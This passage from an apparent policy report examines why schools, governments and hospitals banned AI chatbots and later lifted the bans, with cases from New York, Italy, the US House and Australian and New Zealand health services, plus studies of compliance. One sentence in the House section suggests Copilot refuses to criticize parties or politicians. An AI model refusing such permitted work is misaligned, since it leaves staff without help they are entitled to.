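New York thus bans AI for younger children and trials it with older ones. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use and a 16-year-old can learn to use safely. Samuels worried that younger children would miss the struggle through which they learn to read and solve problems. That harm would be slow and hard to notice, which is a fair reason to be more cautious with them. Older pupils will soon encounter AI at work, so the city has more to gain from learning how to teach them with it.

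The pilots can inform the rules for high schools, but the larger of the two decisions due in 2027 concerns younger children, and evidence about them has to come from elsewhere. If 16-year-olds write better essays after using Quill, the city will have learned very little about whether six-year-olds should practise reading aloud to a machine.

The moratorium could provide some evidence of whether Amira, an AI reading tutor, helps pupils read. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* reports that Amira was in use at 222 schools and that the city said it would turn off the AI. The computerized reading tests that track pupils' progress are exempt from the moratorium, so the city could check whether reading scores grow more slowly than before in those schools, compared with schools that never had Amira. The new limits on screen time would complicate the comparison, but they apply to both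 groups. If growth changes by about the same amount in both groups, removing the tutor probably did little harm to pupils' reading.

### What the pilots can settle by April

A Technology in Schools Coalition of teachers, parents, pupils, officials and experts is due to deliver its recommendations in April 2027. By then, a class that has used Quill for 15 minutes a week since the start of term will have spent about six hours on it, which is unlikely to improve or harm anyone's writing much. High school pupils take most of their state examinations in June, after the recommendations are due.

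The coalition could still learn whether pupils used the tools as intended, what they typed, how often the tools gave wrong answers, and whether pupils did the thinking themselves or clicked until the right answer appeared. Playlab needs particular attention. Mamdani said none of the pilots were chatbots, but Vital City reports that Playlab lets pupils interact directly with chatbots running on models such as Claude and Gemini.

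High schools apply to join the pilots, so the classes taking part may have unusually keen teachers, and comparing them with other classes could give a misleading measure of the effect on learning. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers, at almost no extra cost. Vital City also suggests comparing pupils' work on the same assignment in 2023 and 2027. That would be easy to do, but four more years of access to AI at home may also have changed pupils' essays.

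As supervised trials, the pilots are clearly capped and easy to reverse, since a school would give up only 15 minutes a week of Quill. The monitoring is less certain, because on this point the current policy contains only a statement that the city "is developing a limited evaluation plan". Every product must pass a privacy and security review, but that review does not yet cover whether students learn from the product.

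The city has not published which results would lead it to end or expand a pilot. Mamdani promised to extend or amend the policy according to the results, which is sensible but leaves much undecided. A group of parents and teachers who wanted a two-year moratorium complains that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools. People who hope the pilots succeed have just as much reason to want metrics. Without them, the coalition may not agree on what to conclude if pupils enjoy Edia but their test scores do not change.

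### Los Angeles and the failure of Ed

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, shortly before New York did. By August 2023 the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was considering a more permissive policy. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the district later let pupils aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after they completed a lesson on "digital citizenship".

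On March 20, 2024, the district launched Ed, a learning platform with an AI chatbot. About three months later, AllHere, the start-up that built it, put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had already paid the company about $3 million.

Ed failed because its supplier ran out of money, so this is weak evidence about whether chatbots help or harm pupils. No test of the chatbot's answers would have revealed that financial risk. A small trial might not have revealed it either, but the district would have spent less and made fewer promises before the company collapsed.

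The current moratorium became known on September 2, 2026, the day of New York's announcement, at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that board members were surprised, and that one had believed the previous year's policy was still in force. Senior administrators had imposed the moratorium on their own authority. According to *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026), the board had told the district in April to write a policy limiting screen time. The board approved the limits in June. They did not mention pupils' use of AI, but the administrators thought a moratorium was in the same spirit.

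The ban applies to about 378,000 pupils in every grade. A filter blocks any website or app classed as an AI tool on the district's laptops and tablets, and on a pupil's own device if the pupil signs in with a district account. The district has no other rule about personal devices. Teachers may still use AI.

The moratorium's end date is vague. Blume describes it as lasting for the current school year, but officials also told the board that it would hold until further notice. According to K-12 Dive, the committee will make its recommendations by the end of the 2026–27 school year. That provides a rough review date, but nobody has promised to remove the filter.

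Los Angeles is not running a pilot for pupils, so it will learn little about AI from its own classrooms this year. Like the hospitals that wait for another hospital's trial, it could use New York's results. But its committee holds its last scheduled meeting on April 7, 2027, and New York's recommendations are due sometime that month, so Los Angeles may have to decide before it can read them.

### South Australia's alternative

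At the start of 2023, New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, Western Australia and Tasmania blocked ChatGPT in their government schools. South Australia did not block it, and its education department worked with Microsoft on a chatbot called EdChat. EdChat used the same kind of model as ChatGPT but ran inside the department's own systems, with a filter that blocked unsuitable questions and harmful answers.

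The department tried EdChat for eight weeks in the second half of 2023, with almost 1,500 pupils and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools. New York's cap is more than 30 times the number of pupils in this trial. Pupils asked about topics including cell division and the plot of *Of Mice and Men*. The department was satisfied enough to extend the trial to more schools.

An eight-week trial can show whether a filter works and whether pupils will use a chatbot for schoolwork, but it is too short to show whether they learn more or gradually stop thinking for themselves. Microsoft's account of the trial was favourable, but it sells the filter. South Australia's health department was less willing to experiment and banned generative AI for staff a year later.

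The other states changed course soon after the trial. In October 2023 Australia's education ministers backed a national framework that allowed generative AI in schools from 2024, subject to principles such as privacy, safety and fairness. They had begun work on it before the trial started, so EdChat's results cannot have been the original reason for it. In early 2024 New South Wales followed South Australia's example and began testing its own tool, NSWEduChat, in 16 schools. The tool is designed to guide pupils with questions instead of writing their answers.

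### What had changed

Officials might lift a ban because they have new evidence about harm, the product has become safer, they cannot enforce the ban, or different people have taken office. The same reasons could explain why they bring a ban back.

New evidence about harm explains very little of these policy changes. Banks could point to an encouraging example from Queens in 2023, and Mamdani could point to a lack of good studies in 2026. EdChat's trial came closest to a test, but it mostly tested the filter. A school system that waits for better evidence on chatbots could wait through a child's entire education. Vital City notes that Google was founded in 1998, but the first peer-reviewed research to demonstrate an effective way of teaching children to sort truth from fiction online appeared in 2019.

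Safer products better explain the reversals in Australia, where two states built chatbots with safeguards that the public version of ChatGPT lacked. They do not explain New York's reversal in 2023. OpenAI had released a more accurate model that March, but Banks did not mention it. In 2026, however, New York's restrictions quickly led companies to switch off AI features in some products so they could stay in its schools. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of New York parents, argues in Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. A moratorium by a large buyer, though not by a single small school, can therefore help create the safer product that later justifies lifting it.

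Weak enforcement was probably not the decisive reason for the reversals in 2023. If it had been, it should have discouraged New York and Los Angeles from trying again. New York's pupils could always open ChatGPT at home, and Banks argued that pupils already lived in a world with AI, but he did not say that the block had failed. Enforcement has if anything become harder since then. Google now puts AI summaries at the top of its search results, and Los Angeles has resorted to telling pupils not to interact with them. New York named no clear way of enforcing its 2026 moratorium beyond trusting principals and teachers and reviewing new purchases.

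A change of leaders does not explain the reversals well. Banks was chancellor both when New York blocked ChatGPT and when it lifted the block, and Mamdani and Samuels were in charge for both the permissive guidance of March 2026 and the moratorium of September. New leaders may explain some of the difference in tone between 2023 and 2026, because Banks sought advice from technology companies and Mamdani distrusts their motives. But the change in policy during 2026 was due more to organized parents than to an election.

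The biggest change in New York seems to have been in what officials feared. In May 2023 they worried that pupils would be unprepared for a world full of AI. By September 2026 they worried more that young children would let AI do their thinking for them. Both fears are reasonable, but the city had not measured either risk.

A school may be right to block a chatbot while it knows little about it and to unblock it after learning more, so lifting a ban does not show that the ban was a mistake. New York's block lasted under five months, and pupils lost some supervised practice with a tool that most of their teachers did not yet understand. A critic would have to show that the block was wrong given what officials could have known in January 2023, or that they could have run a safe trial instead. South Australia's trial suggests that they could have, though not before the middle of that year.

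The 2026 moratorium also does not show that Banks was wrong to lift the block. New York's schools had more than three years to find out whether he was, but when the moratorium began, officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, and they declined to release the results of a survey on the question.

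## Government and hospital bans, and why they were lifted

Governments and hospitals that banned chatbots worried mostly about confidential data, whereas school officials worried mostly about learning, which takes years to measure. A supplier can address the worry about data by keeping it on a private server, or by signing a contract not to train on it, without anyone first checking whether the chatbot's answers are good. Officials could therefore relax most of the bans below with very little evidence about errors or harm.

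### Italy's four-week block

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante called this an "immediate temporary limitation", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT across the country, though studies of Italian users suggest that some got around the block. Governments have seldom issued such orders against AI developers. Another example is the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models.

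Ten days before the order, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante's objections went well beyond the breach. On April 11 it listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order suspended, and set a deadline of April 30 for most of the list.

| The Garante's concern | What it demanded | What OpenAI had done by April 28 |
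|---|---|---|
| People did not know how OpenAI used their data | A clear notice, for users and non-users | Published one |
| No legal basis for training on personal data | Rely on consent or "legitimate interest", not on a contract with the user, and let people object | Claimed legitimate interest and gave Europeans a form for objecting |
| False statements about real people | Correct the data, or erase it if correction is impossible | Offered erasure, saying that it could not yet make corrections |
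| No age check, despite a minimum age of 13 | Ask users' age at once, and submit a plan for proper age verification by May 31 | Asked new users for a date of birth, and returning users to confirm that they were 18 or had a parent's consent |
| Public awareness | An information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 | Not yet due |

ChatGPT became available in Italy again on April 28, 29 days after the order. The Garante could check most of the changes by looking at OpenAI's website. It did not have to establish how often ChatGPT generated false claims about Italians or whether any child had been harmed, and the block produced no evidence on either point. Erasure also works one complaint at a time, so removing a false claim that a man is a criminal does not make the model less likely to generate false claims about other people.

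The block worked well, though, as a way to make a supplier act. OpenAI refused nothing and changed several things within a month, and people elsewhere in Europe could also use the objection form.

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the regulator alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the breach, had no legal basis for training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for verifying ages and had never launched the information campaign. The campaign was due two and a half weeks after ChatGPT's return, about eighteen months before the fine. Because the Garante had already lifted the block by then, it could only threaten a fine or a second block.

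The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction. It left open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training, which was the most important of the Garante's objections in 2023. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the original block, but until the Irish regulator formally recognized it in February 2024, any national authority could potentially act. From then on, European data protection law made the Irish regulator responsible for OpenAI, so the Garante should have handed over the file. The judgment concerned the Garante's 2024 decision and not the original block. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

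### Copilot in the US House of Representatives

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives banned the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one. According to the Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Report* (2024), the House gave 200 staff licences for one AI tool, evidently ChatGPT, in exchange for accounts of how they used it. The House collected more than 200 examples and drew on them when it wrote its rules.

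In March 2024 the House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, banned Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The guidance, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". Szpindor's office removed Copilot from the House's Windows devices and blocked it. It said the ban applied to the commercial version, and that it would evaluate Microsoft's planned government version once that became available. Staff knew this evaluation might end the ban, but they didn't know when it would happen, and the timing depended on Microsoft.

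House administrators tested Copilot during the ban in 2024, according to POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan*, so a few technical staff used it while everyone else could not. In September 2024 the House adopted a general AI policy, which included a way to submit new uses for approval and a review at least once a year. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* adds that a working group tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices. The House did much more to learn about AI during its ban than New York's schools did during their first block. But the working group mainly learned what staff would do with a chatbot. Security reviewers had to determine whether Copilot leaked data, and the answer depended on a product that Microsoft was still changing.

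The House reversed its ban on September 17, 2025, when Speaker Mike Johnson announced a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 Copilot licences. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), technical staff had started testing in June, and early adopters and leadership staff would follow between September and November. The new product came with "heightened legal and data protections", but it could also connect to a user's email and files, so a leak could expose more than before. Johnson spoke of savings and of winning the AI race. At the time, AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1. People familiar with the House's operations later said it had also wanted to keep up with the executive branch, which it is supposed to oversee.

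The ban had lasted about 18 months. It was to end only when a safer version of the product was available, and the House did wait for one, but cheap offers and the fear of falling behind probably affected when it lifted the ban.

Stephanie Bice, the subcommittee's chairwoman, told the hearing that 150 Member offices, about a third of the total, had licences by December 2025 (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). Every office became eligible in January, but Microsoft did not begin the training until February. In March, Wilson told appropriators that staff at every session she taught on Capitol Hill were unsure what the rules allowed (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). She was asking for money for a new training office, but others report the same confusion.

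In June 2026 the House released a secure AI chatbot to all staff. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) says this followed "a successful pilot", but the entry does not name the chatbot or the pilot and gives no measure of success. If this was the Copilot pilot, the House expanded access about nine months into a one-year trial. The clearest figure is from August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that roughly half of the 6,000 licences were in use and that House officials had extended the deal.

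Half could be a good result or a poor one. Some staff may have found Copilot useless, some may have preferred Claude or ChatGPT, which they could also use, and some may not have known they were allowed to try Copilot. One possible complaint is that Copilot refuses to criticize parties or politicians, which press secretaries often have to do. Asking staff why they stopped using Copilot, or never started, would have made the pilot more useful to the officials deciding whether to renew.

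It is also hard to tell whether the danger that justified the ban has shrunk. House rules forbid staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot. One congressional aide told the newspaper about loading years of text messages and every phone contact into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. The aide was not sure what the rules allowed. Nobody the newspaper asked knew of anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking the rules, and enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Senator Elissa Slotkin has started unannounced checks. A few dozen such checks across the House would reveal more about leaks than a count of licences.

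The House has reason to be cautious about suppliers. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward 2025) describes a vendor whose technical failings caused one Member's office to lose all its constituent records. Wilson objects that the House reviews every product the same way, whatever its risk, so approval can take over a year and some applicants never get a formal answer. A minor update to an approved program needs less scrutiny than a system that holds constituents' medical or immigration papers.

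### Two Australian health services

South Australia's health department, SA Health, issued its rule on November 28, 2024, but accounts differ on what it forbade. AusDoc reported in April 2025 that the department's chief executive had banned all staff from using generative AI until it had evaluated the risks. A month later, the health minister gave a narrower account in a written answer, Parliament of South Australia's *Medical Diagnosis, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describing an "advisory" that told staff not to enter personal information, or official information unsuitable for the public, into publicly available AI tools. On that account, a doctor could still ask ChatGPT to explain a rare disease if the question contained nothing about a patient.

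The department may have softened its position after the press reported it, or the chief executive may have described the rule loosely. The difference mattered quite a lot to a doctor who wanted to know what was allowed.

The minister also said that the department was working on secure tools, possibly including AI scribes, and that it would test any tool before routine use. In August 2025, about nine months after the ban, the emergency department of Adelaide's Queen Elizabeth Hospital began trialling a scribe built for SA Health. A women's and children's hospital network planned to try a commercial scribe in outpatient clinics the following month. Both trials required the consent of patients or their families.

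In the trial at the Queen Elizabeth, unlike in the House's pilot, clinicians kept writing their usual notes while the scribe ran, so that evaluators could check its accuracy (Premier of South Australia, 2025). This is close to the silent trial described earlier. The planned research phase covered 500 patients over six weeks, but the network was already extending the trial to more clinicians and a nearby urgent care centre "following positive feedback from clinicians", before anyone had analysed the results. Adding sites does make the sample more varied. But positive feedback from doctors is evidence about how the scribe affects their evening paperwork, not about whether its notes are accurate, which was the open question.

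When the department moved from a ban to trials, the government's announcement cited estimates that paperwork takes nearly 20% of doctors' time and that up to 40% of Australian general practitioners already used scribes. These are reasons to want a trial, but they are not the risk evaluation that the department had said it was waiting for. The trials themselves seem to have become that evaluation.

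In June 2026, the Commission on Excellence and Innovation in Health's *Testing an AI scribe in South Australian emergency care* (2026) described the same scribe as still on trial in emergency departments and urgent care clinics. The commission, a state body, had also tried Copilot with its own office staff from August 2025 to February 2026. Staff said they finished routine tasks faster, and the commission passed its findings to the department. SA Health does not appear to have withdrawn the 2024 rule. On the minister's reading, it would not need to, because a rule against typing patients' details into public chatbots still allows a scribe that runs inside the department's own systems.

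Lawyers in the same government's Crown Solicitor's Office may use only a protected version of Copilot. They need an executive's approval and must have the output independently checked before they use it in legal work. The office reviews this policy every six months, whereas SA Health's rule had no review date.

In Perth, South Metropolitan Health Service, which runs five hospitals, banned staff from using AI chatbots for medical notes because one doctor had used ChatGPT to write notes that later went into the patient record system. *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation* (Calafiore, 2023) reports that the service emailed staff on May 8, 2023, telling them to "cease immediately" and that nobody could assure patients' confidentiality. The local president of the Australian Medical Association blamed a lone "medical geek", according to AusDoc's *Doctors banned from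 using ChatGPT to write medical notes*.

The service soon insisted that it had not told staff to give up AI. In The Medical Republic's *Ban on bot use when patient data involved*, it said that it had several AI projects of its own and that the order covered only work involving patient or other sensitive information. Such work makes up most of what a chatbot could help a ward doctor with.

The Perth order stated no condition for lifting it and no review date. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), which took effect 28 months later on September 10, 2025, effectively replaced it. The policy sets mandatory minimum requirements for using AI across Western Australia's public health system. It applies to pilots, free software and work on private devices, so it covers a doctor using ChatGPT as well as a hospital buying an AI scribe. There is no sign that the service formally withdrew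 its email, or that evidence from Perth's hospitals led to the new policy.

### Hospitals that offered staff something else

Providence, the American hospital system with the internal chatbot, had the same worry about data as the Perth hospitals. Its technology team began work on a private version in the summer and released it on December 1. This version did not learn from what staff typed or send it to Microsoft or OpenAI.

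That solved most of the data problem, but Providence learned less about medicine than the 82,000 questions might suggest. By mid-January, 3,400 people had tried the chatbot, under 3% of the workforce. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 46% of them worked in IT, 20% in human resources and 14% in clinical support, and their common requests included a recipe for a healthy meal. A hospital deciding whether nurses should use a chatbot could learn little from this group. A small hospital also can't afford to build its own chatbot, although by 2026 it could buy a protected one.

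Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, has a standing ban on unapproved AI tools, but staff can get tools approved. A summary of the news report *Health NZ staff told to stop using ChatGPT to write clinical notes* describes a memo to mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua area. They may not use free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for clinical notes, and those who do may face disciplinary action. Any AI software must be registered and approved by a national expert group. The staff's union said people were using these tools because of their workloads, and that training would do more good than threats.

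An approved tool was already spreading through the same organization. Health New Zealand had piloted an AI scribe in the emergency departments of Hawke's Bay and Whanganui. RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025) reports that after-hours paperwork fell by 81% and that doctors saw an average of one extra patient per shift. These effects are large, if they last, but they don't show whether the notes were accurate. An academic in primary health care warned that scribes could damage patients' trust.

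The health minister had announced a national rollout in October 2025, shortly before RNZ reported those results. By March 2026 the scribe was in every emergency department in the country, and 1,250 clinicians were using it (McBeth, 2026, *1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe*). Health New Zealand was also arranging more than 1,000 further licences, mostly for mental health teams. Those teams do the same kind of work as the Rotorua staff, whom the organization had forbidden to find this kind of help for themselves.

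### Whether exit conditions made a difference

An exit condition is what must happen before those who imposed a ban will lift it. In the table, Providence has no ban to measure, and Health New Zealand intends to keep its rule in place while it approves tools one by one.

| Case | Stated risk | Length of ban | Exit condition | Evidence gathered meanwhile | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
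| Italy | Unlawful use of personal data, false statements, no age check | 29 days | Published list with a deadline | Changes that anyone could see on OpenAI's site | ChatGPT with notices, an objection form and age questions |
| US House | Data leaking to unapproved cloud services | About 18 months | Evaluation of a government version, undated | Internal Copilot tests, ChatGPT use in dozens of offices | One-year pilot, since extended |
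| SA Health | Release of patient or official data | No withdrawal announced; first scribe trial after about 9 months | Evaluation of the risks, undated | Little before the trials began | Trials of scribes and Copilot |
| Perth hospitals | Patient confidentiality | No withdrawal announced; state policy after 28 months | None | None reported | Mandatory state policy |
| Providence | Staff putting data into public chatbots | No ban | Not applicable | 82,000 recorded questions | Private chatbot from the start |
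| Health New Zealand | Data security, privacy, accountability | Standing rule | Expert group's approval of each tool | Scribe pilots in two emergency departments | Approved scribe, with the rule still in place |

Among the four bans, those with more exact conditions for being lifted ended sooner. Italy's list of conditions was the most exact, and its block was by far the shortest. The House named an event that would end its ban, which lasted 18 months. The two Australian rules seem never to have formally ended.

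These are too few cases to support a strong conclusion, and the schools don't fit the pattern. New York's first school block had no conditions for ending it, yet the chancellor lifted it in under five months.

Italy may also have moved quickly for other reasons. The Garante was dealing with a company that was losing access to a whole country and could fix the faults itself, while the Perth hospitals were instructing their own doctors, who could not change ChatGPT. Privacy notices and age questions take days to write, but a health department needs months of notes to measure how often a scribe is wrong. Officials who expect to lift a ban soon are also probably more willing to write down their conditions for lifting it. Any of these could produce short bans with clear conditions, even if the conditions did nothing to shorten them.

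The cases are better evidence of why it is useful to set conditions for lifting a ban. By April 28, 2023, anyone could see which of the Garante's demands OpenAI had met. People outside SA Health cannot tell whether the evaluation its staff were waiting for has finished, or what it found, so a doctor in Adelaide who thinks the ban has gone on too long has nothing to cite, and neither does a patient who thinks the trials began too early.

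Conditions also need to fall due before the ban ends. OpenAI acted quickly on the demands it had to meet before the Garante would let it return, but the Garante alleged that it ignored one that fell due afterwards. If the House had wanted to know how often staff put constituents' data into chatbots, it should have required spot checks before it handed out 6,000 licences.

An exact condition is still useless if nothing could ever meet it. Wilson gives the example of the Congressional Research Service, which summarizes bills for Congress. The acting Librarian of Congress told a hearing in March 2026 that the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, and that the service has tested AI on bill summaries for years while thousands of bills still have no summary. A better condition would compare the AI's error rate with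 that of the service's own analysts and count the missing summaries as a harm.

Health New Zealand's arrangement avoids the problem of ending a ban, since each approval allows one tool and leaves the rest prohibited. However, it depends on quick approvals. If the expert group took over a year to answer, as the House's reviewers sometimes do, the Rotorua staff would be under an ordinary ban while they waited, with the same workloads that led them to use ChatGPT.

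## Do bans stop people using AI?

Health New Zealand sent its memo to staff in Rotorua because some were already using ChatGPT for clinical notes. A ban that people ignore can be worse than no ban, because they keep using AI without training, an approved tool or anyone checking the results. The more dangerous this hidden use is than open use, the more people have to obey the ban for it to reduce harm.

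### How much use a ban can leave

Suppose a hospital's staff would use AI for 100 notes a week if it gave them a supervised tool, and that each supervised use does 1 unit of harm on average. An unsanctioned use, meaning one that breaks or falls outside the organization's rules, does 4 units. With the supervised tool, the weekly harm is 100. If the hospital instead bans AI and a share $r$ of the use continues, the harm is $400r$. The ban does less harm only if

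$$400r < 100, \quad \text{or} \quad r < \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The ratio of four is only an illustration. If unsanctioned use were twice as harmful as supervised use, up to half of the use could continue under a ban without causing more harm than supervised use would. If it were ten times as harmful, only a tenth could continue.

A ban is harder to justify than it looks because the calculation is based on uses, not people. If 20 of 100 employees use AI ten times a week and the other 80 use it once, the weekly total is 280 uses. If a ban then stops 75 of the occasional users and none of the heavy ones, three-quarters of the staff have obeyed it, but 73% of the use continues.

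It also leaves out the benefits of AI. If each use has a benefit of 0.5, supervised use has a net harm of 0.5 and unsanctioned use a net harm of 3.5, so the ban is better only if less than a seventh of use continues under it. If the benefit is greater than 1, supervised use does more good than harm, and the ban is worse however well people obey it.

Harm is also assumed to add up from one use to the next, which is reasonable for clinical notes. But a single unauthorized user of a withheld frontier model might do most of the damage, so stopping three-quarters of the use would be far from enough.

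The most doubtful assumption is that everyone switches to the supervised tool when the hospital provides one. If staff keep using ChatGPT on their phones, unsanctioned use causes harm whether or not the hospital bans AI.

### What students say they would do

The most direct evidence on compliance comes from students, who say a ban would make them much less likely to use AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) analysed 634 survey responses from students at Middlebury College in Vermont, collected between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these students, 52.5% said they would be likely or extremely likely to use AI with no restrictions, compared with 13.4% under a ban.

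About 26% of the intended use would therefore continue, almost exactly the break-even share. Of the 42.2% who would use AI if there were no explicit policy, about 32% would continue. Both figures count people, so the share of actual use could be higher.

Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, used a better design and found much weaker compliance. In November 2023 they described an imaginary course to 514 students at the Norwegian School of Economics. They told a randomly chosen group that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT, and told the rest that the professor explicitly forbade it. About 80% of the first group said they were likely to use it during the course. In the second group, the figure was 38 percentage points lower for women but only about 18 points lower for men. Contractor and Reyes put the average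 fall at 28.9 points, which would leave about 64% of the intended use in place under the ban.

The difference between 26% and 64% may be partly due to how the questions were asked. Middlebury's students answered for each policy in turn, which could have led them to exaggerate the contrast, while each Norwegian student saw only one version. The Norwegian students were also keener on AI to begin with. In both surveys, students described what they would do, and nobody checked what they did.

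Norwegian women who were not yet using ChatGPT reacted much more strongly to the ban than women who used it occasionally or regularly. If this holds elsewhere, bans mainly deter people who would have used AI little anyway, as in the example of the 20 heavy users. Some Middlebury students complained that a ban puts honest students at a disadvantage to those who secretly break it.

Enforcement can improve compliance, but it requires close supervision. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which some Middlebury students had to work without AI. Two proctors in each computer lab watched for unauthorized use and recorded it on a seating chart, and the students later reported which tools they had used. A school could supervise an examination this way, but not homework, and a hospital could hardly do it on a ward at night.

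There is some evidence that bans changed behaviour on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites whose communities banned AI-generated content at different times. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) finds that people asked more questions after a ban but answered them less efficiently. This suggests some people had been using AI to write answers and stopped. The effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In those fields, people may have ignored the ban or used AI too little for it to matter.

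### What happened to Italy's programmers

The best-known figure on the effects of a ban comes from Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian software developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found more interest in tools that can bypass national blocks. The study does not support the conclusion that the ban severely disrupted Italian programmers' work until they found a way around it.

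Kreitmeir and Raschky's data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and covered just over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it, and subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally.

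The 50% refers to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organization published one. The ban was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points, which is half of that share. These users' total activity on GitHub and two broader measures of their output did not change significantly. Users who listed no organization showed no significant change in any of these measures.

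Even the fall in releases is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. It was also the only statistically significant effect of the ban among the 16 in the paper's main results. If the ban had no effect, 16 independent tests would still have a 56% chance of producing at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

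A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Their main measure was now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. On average 23% did, and the ban made no significant difference to this.

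Users with newer accounts, whom the paper treats as less experienced, did slightly better without ChatGPT. The share who were active on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the three measures of output is significant at the usual 5% level, but a rise in how often projects accepted these users' proposed changes remains clearly significant. Experienced users showed no systematic fall in output, though they may have resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no comparable effect when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, or just before Easter in 2022.

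They suggest that ChatGPT may have given beginners code with errors they could not recognize, or simply distracted them. The revised paper no longer supports the claim that the ban halved output.

The evidence that Italians got around the ban is also weak, and Kreitmeir and Raschky now call it "tentative". Google searches for one kind of tool that can bypass blocks rose sharply on the first working day and fell back over the next three. Use of another such tool was about 9% higher than expected that week. These data don't show how many people reached ChatGPT or whether they were programmers. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers.

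*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about beginners. It tracked the weekly contributions of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it, and compared Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the rest.

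Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier study's short window. This cannot fully explain it, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% for the first week of the ban, which covers nearly the same days. The two studies also measure output differently, compare Italy with different countries and define beginners and experienced users differently. Both include only one country with a ban, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that month could be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

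Bonabi and colleagues argue that few developers bypassed the ban, because the results are similar when they use only data from its first week, before tools for bypassing it could have spread widely. But searches for these tools jumped on the ban's first working day. They also argue that few developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. This difference would be expected if some developers had switched, though it is small enough to be chance.

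If the 6.4% fall in developers' output is real, the ban stopped some people using ChatGPT, but the fall doesn't show how many. It could mean that about a third of all the developers lost ChatGPT and their output fell by 20%, or that nearly two-thirds lost it and their output fell by 10%. Nobody knows how much losing ChatGPT cuts a developer's output, or how many were using it before the ban. Finding no effect would be equally ambiguous, since developers might have ignored the ban, or obeyed it and worked just as well.

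### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, scientific papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. In tests on other abstracts from the same preprint sites, the program was right at least 94% of the time.

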